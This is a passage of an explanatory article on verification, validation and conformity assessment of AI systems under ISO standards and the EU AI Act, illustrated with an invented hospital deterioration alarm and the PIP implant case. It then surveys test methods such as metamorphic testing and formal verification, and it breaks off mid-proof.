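# Verification and conformity testing of AI systems, and their limits for systems that change after deployment

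## The basic terms: risk, risk control, verification, validation and conformity

Verification and conformity testing produce evidence about a technical system. Verification checks, with objective evidence, that the system meets its specified requirements. Conformity testing is the part of conformity assessment that measures the system itself against the requirements of a law, a standard or a contract. This evidence helps people manage risk. Some tests check whether a system does its job, and others check whether the measures meant to prevent harm work.

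The vocabulary is older than AI, and much of it comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two worldwide federations of national standards bodies. Their shared dictionary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), grew out of a short list of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. A product such as a kettle changes little in the year after it passes its tests. An AI system may change much more, because its maker may retrain or update it, its users may reconfigure it, and some systems keep learning in use. A test result from January may therefore no longer describe the system in June.

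### The hospital alarm

Suppose a hospital installs an alarm that predicts which patients on its general wards are about to deteriorate. The alarm and all its figures are invented. Every 15 minutes, a model that the maker trained on past patients' records computes a score from each patient's pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results. When the score passes a set limit, the nurse in charge receives a message. The alarm's function is to flag patients at risk while there is still time to help them.

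The model's most serious hazard is that a patient gets worse but the score stays low, so nobody comes. Two risk controls guard against this. First, an alarm goes off whenever a vital sign crosses a fixed threshold, such as more than 30 breaths a minute, whatever the model's score. Second, a nurse reviews the patients on every shift, including those the model has not flagged, and can call a doctor.

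### The risk management cycle

Two documents describe how a maker should deal with such a hazard. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance for committees that draft safety standards for products of any kind. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, is the risk management standard for makers of medical devices, including software. Both define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

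Both documents allow some risk to remain in a product. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It advises against using the word "safe" as a label because buyers tend to take it as a guarantee, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two makers of hospital alarms could therefore both follow the standard and accept different numbers of missed patients, unless a regulation or a more specific standard sets the limit. In the white paper *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, Jos van Vroonhoven, the convener of the responsible working group, places the criteria in the plan that the manufacturer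 draws up at the start, so that nobody can fit them to the results later.

**Identifying hazards.** The maker starts with the people who will use the system or be affected by it, and with its intended purpose, which is the use the maker specifies. The maker also considers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A nurse who takes the alarm's silence as a sign that a patient is well is misusing it in this sense. The maker has to look for hazards in normal operation and in faults, such as a network failure that delays the laboratory results, and then identify the circumstances in which each hazard exposes someone, called the hazardous situation. Van Vroonhoven warns against grouping these situations together. The risk to a patient missed at three in the morning, with two nurses on the ward, differs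 from the risk to a patient missed during the doctors' afternoon round.

**Estimating risks.** For each hazardous situation the maker estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. One optional method splits the probability of harm, *P*, into two factors:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. If 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate and the model misses 5 of them, *P*₁ is 0.005. If two in five of the missed patients are seriously harmed before anyone notices, *P*₂ is 0.4 and *P* is 0.002, or 2 in every 1,000 patients. The maker then compares this estimate with the criteria in the plan. Milder harms need their own estimates, because a frequent mild harm can be a greater risk than a rare serious one.

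**Choosing controls.** Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a maker should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Design comes first because a property of the design is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may ignore instructions. Van Vroonhoven counts alarms among the protective measures, so the fixed threshold belongs in the second step. The nurse's review is part of how the hospital organises its work and, like instructions, depends on busy people carrying it out. A control can also create a new risk. If the threshold sets off an alarm for every patient who has just climbed the stairs, nurses will learn to respond more slowly to all alarms, including correct ones.

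**Verifying the controls.** The maker must check separately that each control is in place and that it is effective. To check that the threshold is in place, the maker can disconnect the model, feed in a breathing rate of 31, and see whether the alarm sounds. The threshold is effective if it brings help soon enough to the patients whom the model misses. The first check does not test this, so a control can pass it every time and still do little for patients.

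**Judging the residual risk.** Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. If the threshold catches three of the five missed patients and the nurse's review catches one of the other two, *P*₁ falls to 0.001 and *P* to 0.0004, or four patients in every ten thousand. That would satisfy a maker whose plan allowed five. But this result is correct only if *P*₂ is still 0.4, and it may have risen. A patient missed by the model, the threshold and the nurse probably looks well, so the staff may notice the decline later than usual.

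If the residual risk is too high, the maker adds controls. If further control is not practicable, the maker may weigh the risk against the medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the maker must change the device, narrow its intended purpose (for example, by excluding children) or abandon it. The maker must also judge all the residual risks together, since many small risks can add up to a large one, and inform users of any that are significant.

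**Watching the system in use.** ISO 14971 covers the whole life of a device, up to its disposal. After release, the maker has to actively collect information rather than wait for complaints, and check it for new hazards, risks that are no longer acceptable and benefits smaller than expected. If the maker finds any of these, it returns to the earlier steps. The estimate of five missed patients per thousand is therefore provisional, and a hospital that counts nine has grounds to reopen the analysis.

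### Verification and validation

Checking risk controls is a special case of verification and validation. The *verification* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines the term as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Objective evidence is data that supports the existence or truth of something, and can come from a test, a measurement, an observation, a calculation or a review of documents. Validation is confirmation, also through objective evidence, that the system meets the needs of a specific intended use. CertBetter's *What Is the Difference Between Verification and Validation in ISO?*, a web page of practical advice, repeats the common shorthand that verification means checking whether you built the thing right, and validation means checking whether you built the right thing.

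The hospital alarm can pass verification and still fail validation. Its maker requires the model to flag at least 90 per cent of the patients who later move to intensive care, at least two hours before the move. Testers run the model on old records in which 500 patients went to intensive care, and it flags 460 of them in time, or 92 per cent, so verification succeeds.

The hospital then tries the alarm on two wards for three months. Fifty patients there need intensive care, and the model flags 46 of them two hours ahead, which is 92 per cent again. For 41 of those 46, a nurse has already called a doctor before the alarm sounds. This happens because doctors order certain blood tests when a patient already worries them, and the model's score rises as soon as such a test appears in the record. The hospital wanted an alarm for patients its staff would otherwise overlook. The trial finds five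 such patients and produces several hundred false alarms.

More testing against the same requirement would not have exposed the problem, because the requirement does not account for what the staff already knew. The maker can revise the requirement to count only flags raised before anyone on the ward has acted. A later verification will then check for the problem that only the trial had revealed.

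Requirements of this sort are harder to write for a learned model than for a conventional program. The fixed threshold is a conventional program. Its alarm must sound above 30 breaths a minute, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the correct output for any breathing rate. Nobody wrote such a rule for the model. Instead, a training procedure adjusted a large set of numbers until the model's scores fitted what had happened to past patients. If a patient has a slightly fast pulse, a slowly falling blood pressure and a normal temperature, no document specifies whether the model should raise an alarm. The staff may find out only hours later, if at all, because a patient whom they treat early may never show what would have happened without treatment. The maker can still require the model to flag a certain share of a certain group of patients, but this does not specify which individual patients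 the model may miss.

Verification and validation also have a narrower sense in conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 17000, which defines that field's terms, describes verification as confirming that a claim is true and validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended use. Verification in this sense suits claims about past events, such as a score on old records, while validation suits claims about future use. "Plausible" is a fitting standard for claims about future use because nobody can yet collect evidence from future patients.

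### Conformity assessment

ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, process, design, set of data, person or organisation. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general, and the assessment may show that it is not fulfilled. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies, adopts this definition for AI. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that European Union law has nearly the same definition. The EU's AI Act prescribes different assessment procedures for different types of high-risk system.

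Assessors' methods of gathering evidence include testing, inspection and audit. *Testing* determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, such as running the hospital alarm over 500 recorded cases and counting the flags. In an *inspection*, someone examines the object and decides whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. For example, an inspector might judge whether a nurse could read the warning on the alarm's screen from across the room. In an *audit*, assessors collect information and evaluate objectively how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. The object is often a management system, such as the alarm maker's system for recording faults and approving new versions.

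Audits are especially important for software. Software cannot be tested exhaustively, so a check of the finished product gives too little assurance. According to CEN-CENELEC, this is why assessors under the EU's former medical device directives insisted on examining a software maker's whole quality system, including how the maker developed the software and monitored it after release.

*Certification* is an independent body's attestation of conformity, issued after someone reviews the results and decides that they demonstrate conformity. If the maker issues the attestation, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is an accreditation body's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. An attestation provides assurance within a stated scope and is not by itself a legal guarantee.

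The same evidence deserves more or less trust depending on who produced it, and ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes three types of assessment. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product, or pays a consultant to do so under its control. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, like a hospital that tries the alarm on its own records before buying it. The standard also includes consumer groups and regulators that act for users in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The hospital knows its own patients better and may well ask more searching questions, but only the third party can issue a certificate.

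## What a conformity assessment claims

A certificate for the hospital alarm would attest that the alarm met a set of written requirements on the day of the assessment. The hospital wants to know whether the alarm is safe to use on its wards. Getting from "this system passed" to "this system is safe to use" takes four premises:

1. Meeting the requirements makes the risk acceptable.
2. The tests are sufficient to show that the system meets the requirements.
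3. The system behaves in use as it behaved under test.
4. The system in use is still the one that the assessors examined.

Any one of these four claims can be false while the other three are true. The requirements may contain nothing about late laboratory results, so an alarm that meets all of them still misses patients whenever a slow network delays those results. The testers may have run too few cases to tell a model that catches 90 per cent of patients from one that catches 80. Their records may come from a hospital that measures blood pressure every hour, while nurses at the hospital using the alarm measure it twice a day. Or the maker may have retrained the model since the assessment.

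The inference does not work in reverse. An alarm that keeps incomplete logs may fail its assessment and never harm anyone.

### How the EU AI Act applies the inference

The EU's AI Act makes market access depend on this inference. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider (the company that develops or commissions the system and offers it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. After signing a declaration of conformity and adding the CE marking, the provider may sell the system throughout the EU without any authority separately finding that it is safe.

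A system can count as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A system can also count as high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law requires a third party to assess. The hospital alarm qualifies this second way, since EU medical device law normally requires outside review of software that guides treatment.

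The boundary depends on both what the maker intends and what a failure could do. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the Commission's example of a program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its maker may sell it as a way to save fuel, but the draft guidelines treat it as a safety component because a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

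Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products.

**Internal control.** Under Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. The annex itself prescribes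 no tests, so the assessment covers only the test results that the provider includes in its documentation.

**Review by a notified body.** Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the same two things, the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task. It can access the training and test data where it needs them and demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It may examine the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. After approval, it audits the provider periodically.

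The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page that reproduces the article with a summary, shows which systems take which route. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since amended the article and set new dates, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carries the text of that regulation. Together they give the following scheme:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
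|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
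| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and other products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

A company that writes a CV-sorting program therefore does its own assessment, even if it follows no standard. The Commission may later require notified bodies to review such systems, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

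The notified body that reviews the hospital alarm as a medical device also checks it against the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Cars and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, so Article 43 does not apply to them and the AI requirements have to come through each sector's own law. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B.

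A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities treat the system as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence that it does not. The Commission's request for the AI standards limits this presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A provider may choose not to use the standards, but must then demonstrate compliance itself in another way. If suitable standards are not delivered, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which have the same legal effect.

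### Where the Act stands in December 2026

The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet bind any provider. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products in August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore keep using an alarm from 2027 for years without the AI requirements applying to it, though medical device law still would.

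Late standards were one reason for the postponement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They had just under two years to meet the first deadline, April 2025, but missed it and a second one in August 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that a European standard takes six years on average, and that the Commission has proposed changes that would cut this to four.

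One standard, EN 18286, has gone through the whole process. It specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Its presumption of conformity covers Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

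The other standards in the series, including those meant to support Articles 9 to 15, were still in development on 21 October, according to European Parliament Research. One more may have been adopted since then. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports an announcement at a Chinese regulator's press conference on 24 November that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI. Even if this is correct, the standard would give a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

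The provider of a biometric system cannot use internal control until there are cited standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15, so for now it would need a notified body. The maker of a CV-sorting program would still assess its own program, but without a harmonised standard that specifies how accurate it should be.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reported in May 2026 that a number of member states were also late in designating notified bodies. Bodies that already assess medical devices and other Section A products may check the AI requirements under their existing status if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is uncertain how many bodies will be ready when the first requirements take effect in December 2027.

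### Does meeting the requirements make the risk acceptable?

The answer is not obviously yes, because EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. An alarm maker can satisfy a requirement of this kind with a written procedure for testing accuracy, a person responsible for it and a record of every test. None of this sets a limit on how many deteriorating patients the alarm may miss. A good procedure makes it more likely that someone will notice a hazard, but it cannot correct a mistaken assumption that everyone in the company shares. The hypothetical alarm whose scores rose only after doctors had ordered blood tests could have come from a maker with excellent records.

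Other requirements concern the system itself but do not specify the level it must reach. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk acceptable. Two providers can therefore set different limits and both pass, as under ISO 14971. If the provider is also the assessor, it chooses the level, measures the result and judges whether the result is good enough.

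More precise wording would move the difficulty from testing the requirement to justifying it. If the requirement is only that the risk must be acceptable, meeting it makes the risk acceptable by definition, but no test measures acceptability. If the requirement is that the alarm must flag 90 per cent of patients two hours ahead, testers can check the figure, but someone still has to show that missing one patient in ten is tolerable. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties that judgement to the current values of society, and a committee of technical experts has no special authority over those values. The public therefore has an interest in how such committees work. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness in how the AI standards are made.

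Requirements can also miss a hazard entirely. Article 9 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider to look for foreseeable risks, including ones that no standard mentions. But the assessor then works largely from the provider's list. If the provider never thought of a hazard, the file has no control, test or entry for it, and can still look complete.

Some hazards arise only when several products are used together. Suppose a ward has four alarm systems from four makers, and each system produces ten false alarms a day, which its maker reasonably considers tolerable. The nurses hear 40 false alarms a day and begin to respond slowly to every alarm. Each maker can meet its own requirements while the ward becomes more dangerous.

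### Requirements that concern fundamental rights

The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the idea of an acceptable risk is harder to apply to rights. A maker can estimate the likelihood and severity of a physical injury, but there is no comparable scale for an unfair rejection or a loss of privacy. The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring.

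Statistics can help assess fairness, but they do not determine what counts as fair. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A CV-sorting program that makes no mistakes would shortlist those 50 men and 40 women. It would meet the standard of equal error rates, but fail another common measure, equal selection rates, because it selects 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to reject qualified men, accept unqualified women, or both.

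Neither measure shows whether the employer's idea of "qualified" is fair. If the job description requires five years without a career break, for instance, the program may reproduce a disadvantage that a court would consider unlawful. The court would ask what purpose the requirement serves and whether the employer could achieve it in a less harmful way. A conformity test can report the selection rates, but it cannot determine whether the requirement is justified.

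Even collecting the figures can be difficult. To check whether the hospital alarm misses more patients of one ethnic origin than another, its maker needs to know the patients' ethnic origin, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. The 2026 regulation lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

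### The PIP breast implants

A clear and sensible requirement can fail to protect people if assessors examine the paperwork while the factory makes a product that differs from it. This happened with breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system from 1997 and later also examined the design file. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel not approved for this use.

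TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records, which could have shown purchases of the wrong gel, or have the implants inspected. The fraud came to light in March 2010, when the French medicines regulator inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

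Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court held in 2017 that the medical device directive placed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. A notified body had these duties only when there was evidence that a device might not comply, so it could ordinarily complete its assessment without examining any implants. The EU's newer Medical Device Regulation requires unannounced audits and sample testing.

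The inference failed in the PIP case because the implants on sale were not the product described in the file. The requirements did not cause the harm, since the approved gel was the right one. The case matters for AI because both procedures in the AI Act also centre on a quality management system and a technical file. PIP had to deceive its assessor to change its product, whereas a software maker can change a model on every ward overnight in good faith, leaving the file describing a system no longer in use. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but someone first has to recognise the change as substantial.

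### What common requirements still achieve

Defenders of conformity assessment can accept much of this criticism and still argue that buyers, courts and patients would be worse off without common requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as a way to turn legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and mentions that ANEC, a European consumer body, helped to write it. EVS, the Estonian standards organisation, stresses that companies gain legal certainty and a clearer way to show that they comply.

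A common requirement lets buyers compare products. Two makers might each advertise an alarm that catches 92 per cent of patients, but one counts any flag raised before a patient moves to intensive care, even five minutes before, while the other counts only flags raised at least two hours ahead. The figures are identical, but the second alarm is far more useful. A requirement that specified what to count would reveal the difference, even if it set no minimum.

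Written requirements also establish who is responsible. The provider signs a declaration and keeps a file, so after an accident investigators can compare what the company promised with what it delivered. In the PIP case, the approved file did not prevent the fraud, but its specification let French inspectors recognise that the gel was the wrong one.

The strongest part of the defence is that requirements exclude failures that people already understand. If alarms have gone silent in the past because the laboratory feed stopped, a standard can require every new alarm to display a warning when this happens. Even a maker that has never heard of the problem then has to solve it. The more experience the requirements draw on, the better this supports the premise that meeting them makes the risk acceptable. Lift makers have had more than a century of accidents and near misses to learn from, so a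 lift that meets its standards has passed checks for most of the known ways lifts hurt people. Hospitals have used learned alarms for a much shorter time, so a list of requirements written today probably omits some of the ways those alarms will fail.

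## Testing what a learned system does

A functional test needs an input, the system's output, and a way to tell whether that output is right, which software testers call the *test oracle*. For the hospital alarm's fixed threshold, the written rule is the oracle, but the model has no such rule. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the term *oracle problem* for cases where verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible.

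The problem is older than machine learning. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites Weyuker's 1982 work on "non-testable" programs and describes one remedy, the *pseudo-oracle*. Testers give the same inputs to several programs written to the same specification and investigate every disagreement. The method fails when all the programs make the same mistake.

Learned models can also share a mistake. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* compares three types of neural network that predict death in patients who have received blood-forming stem cells from a donor. In one analysis, each type identified more than 90 per cent of the patients who died, with a false alert rate of about 3 to 1. The networks often missed different patients, so comparing their predictions would have exposed some of the errors. But all three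 missed one patient, whose deterioration did not show clearly in the laboratory values.

### Held-out records

The most common oracle is the recorded outcome. Developers set some past records aside before training, run the finished model on them, and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. They should put all of a patient's records in either the training data or the test data, because a model trained on a patient's first hospital stay may do well on the second by recognising the patient.

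A good overall result can hide poor performance in one group. In the invented test from the first section, the model flagged 460 of 500 patients in time, or 92 per cent. Suppose that 420 of them were under 80 and the model flagged 399 of these, or 95 per cent. It therefore flagged 61 of the 80 older patients, or 76 per cent. The alarm meets its 90 per cent requirement but misses almost one in four patients aged 80 or over. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, likewise argues that tests for bias must go beyond aggregate accuracy. However, testers have to choose the groups, and a narrow group may contain too few patients for a reliable figure.

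The choice of measure also affects which errors a test can detect. Many medical studies report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who deteriorates than to a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a software error halved every score. But a patient who should score 0.7 would then score 0.35, and an alarm set to go off at 0.5 would not sound.

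Testing on held-out patient records covers only situations that past patients were in. It also counts a correct warning as a false alarm if early treatment kept the patient out of intensive care.

### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should, so they don't need to know the right output for any single input. They call the expected connection between the two changes a *metamorphic relation*.

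Take a patient whom the hospital alarm scores at 0.42. The tester copies the record, lowers the oxygen saturation from 95 to 90 per cent, and leaves everything else alone. Less oxygen should not make a patient look healthier, so the new score should not be lower, apart from a small tolerance:

*f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) − *ε*

Here *x* is the original record, *x*′ the changed one, *f* the model's score and *ε* the tolerance. With *ε* = 0.01, the new score must be at least 0.41. If it is 0.36, the model violates the relation, and the tester can tell without knowing the patient's outcome. One possible cause is that staff had reacted quickly to low oxygen, so those patients did well and the model learned to associate low oxygen with recovery.

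Other relations require the score to stay nearly the same, for example when the tester changes only the patient's recorded ethnicity. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 relations of both kinds for intensive care models, most of them based on published clinical guidance. Doctors have not yet reviewed the list.

The same researchers tried the method on a simpler problem, using public data on 303 patients examined for heart disease. They trained three models on 80 per cent of the patients and tested five relations on the other 61. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.849 to 0.900. The table shows how often each model violated each relation.

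| Change to the record | Expected effect on the score | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age up by 5 years | No decrease | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure up by 15 mmHg | No decrease | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol up by 30 mg/dl | No decrease | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression up by 1 | No decrease | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
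| Sex swapped | No change | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate a poor blood supply. A model that lowers its estimate of risk when it is present has learned something wrong, despite a good AUROC.

The data themselves may be wrong. Wu and colleagues count 54.5 per cent of the patients as having heart disease, but the figure in the original data is 46 per cent. A widely copied version of the file has the two outcomes reversed. If the researchers used that version, their models learned to predict health instead of disease, which would explain many of the violations. The AUROC could not have revealed the error, because the outcomes in the test records would have been reversed too.

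In the last row, a score that changes with the patient's sex may be correct, because heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age. A violation can therefore mean that the relation is wrong. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) gives a simple case, in which testers expected a function's output to stay the same after they added a constant to each of its inputs. A function that adds numbers failed this test every time, even though it was working correctly.

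The same difficulty arises with language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 561,000 test runs. One relation required a model to give the same answer when the input was paraphrased. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed. They examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60 per cent were real faults. Tests with human-labelled answers found more faults overall, but metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled tests missed.

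A model can also satisfy a relation and still be useless. If the hospital alarm gave every patient a score of 0.1, it would pass every test described here, because the score would never fall or depend on ethnicity.

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019) notes that a fault in a learned system may be in the data, the software framework or the program. Wu and colleagues imitated a data fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure value and retraining their models. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007. They report that the violation rate for blood pressure shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points, but this was because their plausibility filter rejected every changed record. For example, a reading of −130 became −115, still far below the filter's minimum of 80. A simple range check on the inputs would also have found the fault.

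### Searching for failing inputs

Testers can also look for failures directly. For the hospital alarm, they might take a patient whom the model correctly flags and search for a small change in the readings that silences the alarm. If raising the heart rate from 118 to 119 beats a minute silences it, the model is unstable at that point.

When testers have access to a neural network's internals, they often use *projected gradient descent*. The program calculates how the output responds to each input, moves the inputs a small step in the direction that makes the output worse, and brings them back into the permitted range if they have left it. It repeats this many times, usually from several starting points. Without that access, testers can spread trial inputs evenly over the range and then search more closely around those that produced the most extreme outputs.

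A failing input proves that a failure exists, because anyone can run the system on it and see the result, but a search that finds no failures proves much less. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely a tool's search results can vary between sets of problems. One entry, SuperSimple, relies on projected gradient descent to find failures. On 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, it found 662 failures, as many as the winning tool. On another set, whose designers had hidden failures from this kind of search, SuperSimple found none and the winner found 45.

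Testers must also decide which inputs are possible. A search may find that the alarm fails when the lower blood pressure value exceeds the upper one. No patient has such readings, but a faulty monitor might send them, so the failure may still matter.

### Scenarios and simulations

The hospital alarm works over hours and depends on monitors, a network and nurses, so a scenario test specifies a sequence of events. In one scenario, a patient's blood pressure falls steadily for six hours, the laboratory feed stops in the third hour, and two other patients trigger alarms in the fourth. The tester checks whether the nurse in charge receives a message about the first patient in time.

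A simulation lets the maker run thousands of variations without endangering anyone. It also eases the oracle problem, because the tester decides in advance when the simulated patient will deteriorate. When there is more than one correct way to behave, testers can combine simulation with metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes pairing a *source* test with a *follow-up* test derived from it. A tester might fly a simulated drone through a course, rotate the whole course by 90 degrees, and expect the drone's path to rotate with it.

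These tests can reveal failures between components that a test of the model alone would miss. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the complete system, such as a self-driving car, behaves correctly. But a simulation contains only what its makers know and choose to include. If simulated nurses always answer within two minutes, the simulation cannot show what happens when nurses are too busy to do so. Zhou lists simulation alongside trials in real use and expert assessment, which can expose such omissions.

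### Repeated runs

Some systems give different outputs for the same input. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so one successful run does not show that the next will succeed. As Zhou explains, testers often have to define correct behaviour statistically instead of specifying a single expected output.

Suppose the alarm's maker adds a language model that writes a short summary of the patient's condition for the nurse. The tester runs it 200 times on one record, and six of the summaries fail to mention the falling oxygen level. A single run would probably have missed this problem. The requirement must therefore specify what rate of omissions is tolerable, and the tester must run the model enough times to check that rate.

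Running the language model repeatedly on one record shows only how the output varies for that patient. If the model misreads an abbreviation every time, 200 runs will produce 200 summaries with the same error. Testers can hold the model's random choices constant to make a test repeatable. This helps programmers find a fault, but the testers then see only one of the outputs that nurses could receive.

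### Proof over a whole set of inputs

All of these methods check a finite number of inputs. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a specified set, even if the set is infinite.

A small example shows how this works for a neural network. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be any numbers between 0 and 1, and let

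*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

The task is to prove that *y* is never greater than 1. The quickest method, *interval bounds*, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation:

1. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, *y*, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because one difference is always the negative of the other. Splitting the inputs into two cases restores this connection:

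- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second term is 0, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
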